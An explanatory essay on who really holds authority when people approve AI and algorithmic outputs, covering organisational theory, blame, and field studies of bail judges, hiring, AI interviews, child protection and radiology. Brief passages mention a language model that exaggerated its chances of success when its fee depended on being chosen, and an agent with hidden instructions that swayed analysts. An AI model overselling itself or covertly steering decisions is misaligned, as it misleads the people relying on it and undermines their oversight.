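A manager who approves an AI's analyses has the right to decide, but if she can't judge them, the AI's output largely determines what the organisation does. When a decision goes wrong, she may take the blame for something she barely controlled. Whether that is fair depends mostly on conditions her employer sets, such as her workload and what happens to her when she disagrees. Most research on these questions is theoretical, with few experiments.

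### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects. Some would be disastrous, so if neither knows what the projects are worth, they choose none rather than pick one at random. Both can make an effort to find out. If the boss finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it as long as their interests are close enough.

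Suppose a bank's head of lending investigates one in ten sets of projects well enough to choose for herself, while her analyst does so for eight in ten. If their successes are independent, she makes the choice 10% of the time, he effectively makes it 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), and the bank does nothing in the other 18%. She signs every approval, including those for projects he chose. If his favourite benefits the bank 70% of the time and does no harm otherwise, approving it unchecked is better than doing nothing, so she isn't being careless.

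Authority also affects effort in the model. The more often the boss investigates, the more often she overrules the subordinate, and the less reason he has to do the research. She may therefore gain by handing him the decision, or by being too busy to check much, because he then works harder. However, he sometimes picks a project that suits him and not her.

In November 2026, the management scholar Nicolai Foss applied this distinction to AI agents in an essay that Heil (2026) summarises in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. In his example, a manager signs off an investment, but whoever researched it has effectively made the choice. An agent can now do that research. Foss cites the farming experiment, in which analysts sided with the agent on 86% of their choices, as evidence that an agent can strongly influence a decision without formally making it. He warns against treating 86% as the rate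 at which experts generally defer.

Faster analysis can reduce the manager's real authority even if she works as hard as before. Suppose an AI agent replaces the analyst and analyses every proposal. If the manager investigates 10 out of 100 herself, the agent's output determines the other 90. If the agent then triples the number of proposals and she has no more time, she investigates 10 out of 300 and controls about 3% of the decisions she signs.

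### Where the comparison with a subordinate fails

Foss points out that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. This removes one of the main reasons to delegate in Aghion and Tirole's model. An analyst who expects his boss to overrule him does less research, but an AI agent runs the same analysis however often the manager rejects the result. The manager can check its work as much as her time allows without reducing its effort. She can also have it argue for the opposite recommendation, or repeat the analysis twenty times under different assumptions, which few colleagues would agree to do.

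In other ways an agent is harder to manage. A boss usually has some idea of what her analyst wants, perhaps a bonus or a favourite project, and can discount his advice accordingly. A model's leanings come from its training and instructions, and she may not know what they are. The farming analysts, for example, knew nothing of the hidden instructions. If an investment fails, she can ask the analyst what he knew when he proposed it, and he may lose his job. Nobody can discipline an agent, so the people around it have to answer for its work.

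The contrast between AI and human analysts can be overstated. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested exaggerated its chances of success when its fee depended on users choosing it, much as an analyst might oversell his own project.

### Giving the AI authority can make people work less

Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an employer who can give authority to a worker or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, which is a reason to give it authority. But the worker still has to make an effort to learn which option is best, and she has less reason to do so if the AI will probably decide anyway.

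A simplified version shows how this can reverse the employer's choice. Suppose the bank wants a loan officer to phone each applicant's employer before the model runs. A call takes ten minutes, and she thinks the call is worth thirty minutes of her time if her answer will decide the case. She is right on 90% of files when she has called and 60% when she hasn't. The model reaches a clear answer on 80% of files and is right on 95% of those.

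If the officer decides every file, she makes the calls, and the bank gets 90% right. If the model decides the files on which it has a clear answer, her view has only a one in five chance of counting. A call is then worth at most six minutes of her time but takes ten, so she stops calling. If the bank assumed she would keep calling, it would expect to get 94% right (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 90%). It would actually get 88% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%), and would have done better to leave every decision to her.

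A less capable model could help. If it reached a clear answer on only 60% of files, a call would be worth twelve minutes to her, so she would make it, and the bank would get 93% of files right. Athey and colleagues similarly conclude, in general terms, that an employer who needs the worker's effort is more likely to give her authority, may invest less in making the AI reliable, and may adopt a biased AI.

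The example depends heavily on the order of events. If the AI runs first and passes the officer only the unclear files, she knows that her answer will count. She makes those calls, the bank gets its 94%, and nobody wastes time on the other files. Deferral therefore solves much of the problem when the information can wait. It doesn't help if the officer has to ask about a fall in income while the applicant is sitting in front of her. The bank could instead reward her for recording useful facts, whoever makes the decision. Some officers would also make the calls out of professional pride. Field studies would have to measure how strongly real employees respond, because the theoretical model only assumes that they do.

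### Who sees the options first

Authority also depends on the order in which people and machines handle a decision. Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish full delegation to an AI; sequential decisions, in which one party's output becomes the other's input; and aggregation, in which a rule such as a vote combines their judgments. They argue that the choice should depend on how precisely the organisation can specify the problem, how many options it has, how quickly it needs an answer, and whether the process must be explainable and the result repeatable.

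| Structure | Example in a bank | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | A model settles all small overdraft requests | The rules and cut-offs, but not individual cases |
| AI first, then a person | A model shortlists 20 of 500 job applicants and a recruiter picks one | The choice among the 20 |
| Person first, then AI | A manager proposes three sites for a branch and a model picks one | Which sites the model considers |
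| Aggregation | Four committee members and a model each have one vote | Four votes of five, if members form their views without the model |

Full delegation suits fast, repetitive decisions that the bank can specify precisely. Having a person go first works for problems whose options are hard to list but easy to compare, and having the AI go first works when there are too many options for a person to read.

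When the AI goes first, the recruiter has formal authority over the appointment but no real authority over the 480 people she never sees. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by a technology executive, gives the same example and adds a credit officer who studies a risk score and a procurement director who receives a ranked list of suppliers. In each case, the system has already determined what the person pays attention to.

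Screening applicants twice also changes the mix of errors. Suppose the model and the recruiter each let through 80% of good applicants and 20% of weak ones, and their errors are unrelated. Together they let through 4% of the weak applicants but reject 36% of the good ones. The recruiter can't learn about the good applicants the model rejected unless the bank adds some of the rejected applications to her pile.

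Under aggregation, a model with one of a committee's five votes may have more influence than one vote would give it. If two of the four human members base their views on its report, its output may effectively decide three votes, a majority. To keep the votes independent, the committee could collect members' votes before it circulates the report.

Phanish Puranam (2021) treats arrangements like these as an organisation design problem of dividing work between people and algorithms and then integrating the results. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, cite him when they urge designers to look beyond the individual user to everyone with a stake in the decision, including people it affects who have little say in it. They suggest asking who has authority over whom, and what each person has already committed to. For the bank, this would mean finding out whether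 the recruiter can ask for a longer shortlist, and from whom, before redesigning how the shortlist looks.

### Three approvals of one analysis

Organisations often require several people to approve an important decision so that one person can catch what another misses. This works only if the approvers can make different mistakes.

Suppose the bank's lending, risk and finance departments must all approve a new loan product. Working from the original documents, each would miss a particular flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But suppose they all rely on a summary from the same AI system, which leaves out the flaw 10% of the time. When it does, none of them can find the flaw. The overall chance that all three miss it rises to about 10.7% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008).

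Adding a fourth approver who reads the same summary would lower this only to 10.1%. If one of the original three read the documents instead of the summary, the figure would fall to 2.7%. Foss likewise distinguishes several human approvals from several independent evaluations.

Buying a second AI system doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, points out that different systems may reuse the same data or the same framing of the question. One well-supported analysis can be easier to inspect than several whose overlap nobody has traced.

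Hill also describes how a decision can fail even though everyone does competent work. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Along the way, an important assumption or doubt drops out, which Hill calls "qualification attrition". If a caveat has a 90% chance of surviving each of the three handovers, it reaches the executive only 73% of the time.

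A short summary can keep a decisive caveat that would be hard to find in a long report. Explaining the model better doesn't help if the caveat is dropped two steps after the model has finished. Hill has not tested the theory, and caveats were disappearing from briefings long before AI. But AI systems produce and recombine summaries much faster, which creates more chances to lose them. The bank could reduce the risk by attaching the main assumptions to the recommendation in a fixed form that nobody may shorten later.

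Approvers can also carefully check the wrong thing. At a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, Heil watched users confirm that an answer had sources without checking whether those sources were current. Nobody had updated them in 2026.

### The moral crumple zone

When a decision goes wrong, investigators usually find the approver's name first. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

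One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control-room light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the operators' and pilots' mistakes, although designers and managers had helped create the conditions for them.

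After a run of defaults, a bank's internal inquiry could easily find that the same officer signed every loan without examining who set her target of forty files an hour or who decided not to show her the model's error rate for self-employed applicants. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements involve many technical design decisions and often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid unproductive "scapegoating" when assigning responsibility.

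Users of AI agents are in a similar position. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that users currently do almost all of it. Companies tell users in their guidelines to audit outputs and double-check for mistakes, but users mostly lack the tools to do this well.

An operator can still be to blame. An officer who had ten minutes for each file, and the relevant documents in front of her, has no such excuse for signing without reading them. The officer, her manager and the model's developer can also all be responsible for the same bad loan, since one person's responsibility does not in itself reduce another's.

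### Feeling responsible for a crash

The drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, from February 2026, tested when overseers feel responsible. The analysis covered 274 people recruited online, who watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each video stopped and showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. The right action always remained available in the first nine situations, but every action in the tenth led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure.

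People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with more. They also made faster and more accurate decisions, which is unsurprising because the AI had left them only the right answer. They could still reject it, but did so in only about 3% of decisions. Felt responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six choices. The researchers conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers might be tempted to leave a choice that makes no real difference.

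In the tenth situation, no action could have saved the drone, but participants who could choose between at least two actions still felt more responsible than those who could not. People may therefore accept blame for an outcome they couldn't have prevented if the interface gave them a choice, so an employer can't show that its arrangements are fair by asking reviewers whether they feel responsible.

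According to the paper's abstract, the AI's rated responsibility did not differ between conditions, but the results include a significant difference. Judgments of the developer did not differ between conditions, and participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible, which suggests that they treated the AI as a moral agent. Most philosophical accounts deny that AI is a moral agent, and the researchers worry that an overseer who believes it is one may assume that it has already taken moral considerations into account. The participants were novices and no real drone was at risk, so a professional whose licence depended on the outcome might respond differently.

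### The people around the system

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interactions with other people and is not just an individual attribute. If so, an overseer's ability to question an AI depends partly on whom she works with.

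AI can weaken the relationships between colleagues. An officer who has an exact-looking score or a well-written rationale may no longer ask a colleague about a strange file. She loses a second opinion, and both of them lose a chance to learn from the file. Developers and users also need each other, since users know what the data leave out and developers can change the model. If several officers notice that the model treats parental leave as a loss of income, their overrides help only the applicants whose files they handle. If they also report the problem, the developers could fix it for everyone.

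Contact with the people affected matters for the same reason, since an applicant is often the only person who knows why his income fell.

Banks bases a theory of oversight on studies of expertise, but doesn't test whether teams with better relationships catch more of an AI's errors. If colleagues all use the same system, talking to each other may only confirm what it told them, just as three approvals can rest on one summary. Colleagues help most when they bring separate knowledge of the case, or when at least one of them hasn't seen the AI's answer. Still, the theory identifies something that tests of individual reviewers can't detect. A bank could accurately measure what share of errors each officer catches without learning that nobody passes on what they find.

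### What a fair arrangement requires

It is reasonable to hold an overseer responsible only for what she could have noticed and changed. Foss lists three conditions for real oversight: expertise, independent judgment, and effective authority, which includes time, access to information and freedom from pressure to approve. In practice, that freedom requires protecting the overseer when she disagrees.

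The time an officer has for each file limits what she can fairly be held responsible for. If she has ninety seconds per file, that includes missing a debt listed on the first page, but not failing to make a three-minute call on every application.

She also needs some information from outside the system she is checking. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in September 2026 that it wants reviewers of automated decisions to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. For the officer, the outside information could be the applicant's original documents or his telephone number, along with the model's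 error rate for people like him.

Skill is harder to guarantee because using the system may affect it. Foss asks how junior analysts will learn to evaluate competing methods if they routinely accept the one an AI proposes. The legal scholar Thomas Smith raises a related problem in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). When an AI's advice is reliably better than a person's own judgment, following it is often rational. But after a career of sound decisions to follow it, the person may no longer be able to exercise meaningful control. Encouraging them to be braver won't help, because timidity didn't cause the problem. The colonoscopy studies differ on how quickly such a loss happens, if it does. Foss suggests presenting analysts with competing approaches and their assumptions so that they have something to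 judge.

Smith's essay is also relevant to protection, because it describes institutions that demand reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation. Suppose the officer loses ten points in her annual appraisal for an override that turns out badly and gains two for one that turns out well, while nothing happens if she wrongly agrees with the model. She then has reason to override only when she is more than 83% sure that the model is wrong (10 ÷ 12). If she is 75% sure, she will sign a refusal that is probably wrong. With equal gains and losses, she would override whenever she was more than 50% sure. Because people often override too much, the bank may want a higher bar than that, but it should set the bar deliberately, not as a side effect of appraisal scoring.

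The officer controls almost none of these conditions. Her manager sets the workload, the developer and the IT department determine what she can see, and senior management decides what consequences she faces for an override. If a bad loan is approved because one condition was missing, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever could have provided it. The officer is still partly responsible if she knew she couldn't check the files properly and could safely have said so, but kept signing.

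Foss would let AI make some decisions without a person, because it may handle them better. If the bank lets the model settle small loans alone, no officer signs off on them. The executive who chose to delegate those loans, and who has the authority to stop delegating them, should therefore answer for the results. That executive needs the same four things as the officer, starting with regular figures on how often the model is wrong.

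## What has happened when organisations used algorithms in real decisions?

In field studies, giving staff an algorithm has often improved their decisions, but their overrides have often made results worse than the algorithm would have achieved alone. The main exception is child protection, where social workers who saw a risk score protected children better without simply following it. Most of the systems studied were scoring tools or image classifiers, and only one used a language model.

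### The outcomes nobody sees

A bank can't easily tell whether its officers' overrides help, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Suppose a bank's loan officer lends to 80 of 100 applicants. The model, also limited to 80 loans, would have chosen 70 of the same people, and 5 of those 70 default. The officer also lends to 10 people the model would have refused, and 2 of them default, bringing her total to 7. The model would instead have lent to 10 people she refused. If none of them would have defaulted, the model's total would have been 5, and her overrides added 2 defaults. If 5 would have defaulted, its total would have been 10, and her overrides prevented 3. The bank can't tell from its records which is true, because it never lent to those 10 people.

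Because of this gap, a default appears in the accounts when the officer wrongly grants a loan against the model's advice, but nobody finds out when she wrongly refuses a good customer, who goes elsewhere. She could lower her default rate by refusing more people, so the example has her and the model grant the same number of loans.

Assigning cases at random helps, because each officer then gets a similar mix of applicants. If one officer lends to nearly everyone the model would accept, her default rate on those applicants is roughly what the model's would have been, including for the kinds of people her stricter colleagues refuse. If no officer is that lenient, an analyst can extrapolate. For example, if officers who approve 80%, 90% and 95% of these applicants have default rates of 8%, 9% and 9.5%, a straight line through those figures reaches 10% at full approval.

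Researchers can also show staff the algorithm's output in a randomly chosen set of cases, then compare those cases with the rest on an outcome they can observe for everyone. This measures the overall effect of the advice on decisions, but it doesn't show whether a particular override was right or how the algorithm would have done alone.

### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 judges who decided which defendants to release before trial in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The analysis relies on how cases were assigned to judges. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new offence. An algorithm scored both risks by adding up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, and recommended release or detention. The data cover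 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

Judges worked in shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got. Some judges released nearly everyone, which allowed the researchers to extrapolate to what would have happened if all defendants had been released. Without this extrapolation, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have done worse than the algorithm, depending on whether all or none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

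With the extrapolation, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have. On average, misconduct among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, but this figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90% estimate is more robust, falling to 87% when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants.

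The comparison with random choice is so unfavourable because 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, while the estimate for all defendants is 14.7%. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, but raised the number of incidents from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit them.

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, so their better results didn't come simply from following it more often. Experience, political affiliation and having worked as a prosecutor made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in this group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

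The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed this model, so whatever else they considered was helping. The weaker judges did worse than the model, which suggests that whatever else they considered was mostly noise.

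In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after a weaker judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell, by about 12 percentage points at its lowest. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

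### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In hiring, firms can't observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half the workers who left did so within 99 days, although the firms had paid for several weeks of training. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality. An algorithm used the results to rate each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier workers had performed. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

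The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. But managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner.

To measure overruling fairly, the researchers accounted for the applicants each manager could choose from. Suppose a manager has three green applicants and two yellow ones for two jobs, and hires one of each. Hiring the yellow applicant over the two green ones she turned down counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellow applicants over all three green ones would have counted as six, so her exception rate is two out of six, or 33%. The average rate was 22%. Across 445 managers, a rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying in the job for about 6% less time, after adjusting for location and the mix of applicants.

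This comparison is weaker than the one for judges. The firms didn't assign applicants to managers at random. The data also include hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had ignored the test. But the result was similar when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

Hoffman and colleagues also had some evidence of how long passed-over applicants would have stayed, because managers sometimes hired them a month or more later. Once hired, green applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant, and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants who had lost out to a yellow one stayed 4% longer, a difference that chance could explain. If managers had been spotting hidden talent, the lower-rated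 applicants they chose first should have stayed longer, though the people a firm hires later may not be typical of everyone it passes over.

The researchers found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour at the six firms where they could check it. This is evidence against the possibility that the managers were choosing productive workers over loyal ones. The managers didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they may rarely have seen their own hiring mistakes. Their judgment might be worth more in more complex jobs, where an interview can reveal more that a test misses.

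### An AI interviewer and a human recruiter

A recruitment company in the Philippines reversed the division of labour that Meehl favoured by having an AI gather the information and people make the decision. In an experiment that ran from March to June 2025, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned applicants for entry-level customer service jobs to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent built on a language model, or a choice between the two. A recruiter always reviewed the interview and a separate test before deciding.

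| Outcome, as a share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Only 15% of the company's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would lead to more offers. The extra offers don't seem to have gone to weaker applicants, since about 82% of those who started were still employed there a month later in both groups. In a later revision, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in new hires' productivity. A month is a short time, but the comparison includes everyone assigned to each interviewer, so it doesn't require guessing what would have happened to rejected applicants.

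The AI covered at least ten of the 14 standard topics in 50% of interviews, compared with 25% for recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel think the fuller information explains the gain. Speed may also explain some of it, because the AI interviewed people much sooner after they applied, and slow recruiters in this industry lose applicants to competitors. The AI had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and another 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

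Recruiters scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own but relied less on those scores when making decisions. When a recruiter had conducted the interview, applicants who scored one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to get an offer. When the AI had conducted it, the difference was about 4 points, and recruiters gave more weight to the language test. This could be a mistake, or sensible if recruiters pick up things in their own conversations that a recording doesn't convey. The experiment can't settle this, because nobody observed how the rejected applicants would have performed.

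Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as one led by a person, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

### Which families to visit

Child protection agencies in the United States receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports in one county. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report for a few minutes and decided whether to send an investigator. They sent one in about 30% of cases. For a random set of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. A fairly simple statistical model calculated the score from past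 records that the workers could already look up. Teams didn't have to consult the score, but did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so the comparison largely avoids the problem of unseen outcomes.

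The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers were also considering how much good a visit would do. For example, one child might have a 40% risk of serious harm, which a visit would lower only to 35% because investigators already know the family well. Another might have a 20% risk, which a visit would lower to 8%. The score would rank the first child higher, but visiting the second would prevent more harm. Notes from the team discussions fit this explanation. When the score was available, workers seem to have talked more about family structure and what had changed since earlier reports, possibly because they spent less effort piecing together the family's history.

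The trial couldn't directly test whether the algorithm would have done even better alone, because leaving the decision to it was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimated limits on how well it could have done and concluded that teams with the score probably did better. The evidence for this is weaker than for the 21% result, which comes from the random assignment itself.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports another randomised trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records. Here the score did lead to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and it reduced later reports of maltreatment. Some of that reduction may have come from the placements themselves, since a child who has left home is less exposed to harm there. A foster placement is also a serious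 intervention, so fewer reports alone don't show that each child was better off.

Neither trial found that the score widened racial disparities. In the first, gaps in harm between groups roughly halved, but the change was not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Grimon and Mills report that an earlier version of that paper found smaller racial disparities in interventions, but used a method close to a before-and-after comparison. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, so independent evaluations would be valuable.

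### Radiologists and a second opinion

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues used historical cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. On average, patients' clinical histories helped and AI predictions did not. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), the registration for one part of the work, lists its dates as January to May 2022.

The radiologists' two mistakes, underweighting the AI and treating its prediction as independent evidence, don't cancel out, as a simple example shows. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray, and the radiologist and the AI each raise that to 80% because of the same shadow. The AI's prediction adds no new information, so the combined estimate should stay at 80%. If the radiologist treats the two opinions as independent, she multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and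 gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If she also gives the AI only half weight, counting its odds as 2 to 1, she gets 8 to 1, or 89%, which is still too high.

Now suppose the AI uses evidence she missed and puts the probability of disease at 20%. If their evidence is entirely different, she should end up at 50%. If she gives the AI's estimate half weight, she ends up at 67%. Half weighting therefore makes her too confident when the AI relies on the same evidence she does, and changes her mind too little when it has new evidence.

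Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar case in an editorial, described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). However, radiologists in the Swedish screening trial saw the AI's scores and found more cancers, which is a reason not to apply this advice everywhere.

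An observational study, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, suggests why some doctors make little use of an AI's opinion. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) followed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer and estimate the age of bones. The tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first judgment without giving reasons. In one department, the radiologists developed ways of checking the AI's result against their own knowledge and regularly took it into account. Radiologists in the other two departments developed no such methods, and the AI had little influence on their conclusions. The study shows that giving experts an AI tool may change very little if they have no way to check its results. It doesn't show which department made better diagnoses.

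### Car parts

Retailers can see the results of their decisions much sooner than courts or banks can. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a seller of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides lowered profits overall but raised them for products whose sales were still growing. This is probably because a new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, so the merchant's knowledge of the market matters more. For an established product, the history already reflects most of what the merchant knows. Overrides also hurt sales at the fashion company with the readable stocking algorithm.

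### Fear of blame

People also override an algorithm, or follow it, to protect themselves. The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in Kentucky in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions of risk stayed the same.

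Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face for mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official tool advised it. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because judges can also learn from a recommendation how much risk the authorities are willing to accept. Some may have changed their decisions for that reason, without thinking about blame.

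*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so electoral pressure made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making them use it better.

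Fear of blame is especially harmful when only one kind of mistake is visible. A defendant who commits a violent crime after release may be in the news the next day, but nobody can identify the detained defendant who would have committed no crime and turned up for trial. A judge who wants to avoid blame will therefore prefer to risk detaining someone unnecessarily. A loan officer whose manager sees only defaults has the same reason to refuse too many applicants.

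### Why discretion helped in some places

The studies seem to disagree about human judgment partly because they compare different things.

| Decision | What people could add | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Mental health, drug use, ability to pay | Judges with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone | About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
| Entry-level hiring | Impressions from interviews and CVs | Managers who overruled the test more or less often | More overruling went with shorter employment |
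| Child protection | The new allegation and recent changes in the family | Teams with and without the score | 21% fewer injury admissions with the score |
| Radiology | The patient's clinical history | Radiologists with and without AI predictions | No average gain from the predictions |
| Car parts | Knowledge of newer products | Results with and without merchants' overrides | Lower profits overall, higher for growing products |

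The child protection trial directly measured augmentation, meaning whether people do better with an algorithm than without one, while the bail study measured whether judges with an algorithm could beat the algorithm alone. Both results could hold in the same organisation. The hiring study came close to showing this, because the test improved hiring but managers who often overruled it hired people who left sooner.

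Part of the disagreement is real. Grimon and Mills's estimates suggest that social workers with a score did better than the score alone would have, and most of the judges did not. Both groups decided in minutes, so haste can't be the main reason. A more likely reason is that they had different information. The social workers had a new report about the child, which the algorithm didn't use, and the score covered the past records they would otherwise have had to search. The judges mostly decided from a written report before the hearing, and defendants rarely had a chance to tell them anything new. The judges had some information the algorithm lacked, such as notes about mental illness, but they also saw details like an out-of-state address, which weaker judges took too seriously.

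The social workers also decided in groups, with one person looking up records while another took notes, whereas a bail judge decided alone. If one social worker was still upset about last week's case, four others could disagree. Group decision-making is only a plausible explanation, because the researchers didn't assign people to work alone or together, though Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams.

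The kind of judgment mattered too. The social workers had to decide where a visit would help most, which the score didn't predict. The judges had the much narrower task of predicting the same misconduct as the algorithm. This is close to the comparison Meehl set up, in which people have done worse since the 1950s. A loan officer who only estimates the chance of default has a task like the judges'. If she finds out about the parental leave, or suggests a smaller loan that the applicant can afford, her work is closer to the social workers'.

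Even within one job, a single rule for everybody would waste some people's skill. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance, so the differences between judges weren't just luck. A court could in principle let the best judges override the algorithm freely and restrict the rest, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify most of them reliably, even with more than three years of records. A bank with a few dozen officers would have the same difficulty. It might do better to restrict overrides according to the reason given, accepting those that cite a specific fact missing from the file and asking a colleague to review the others.
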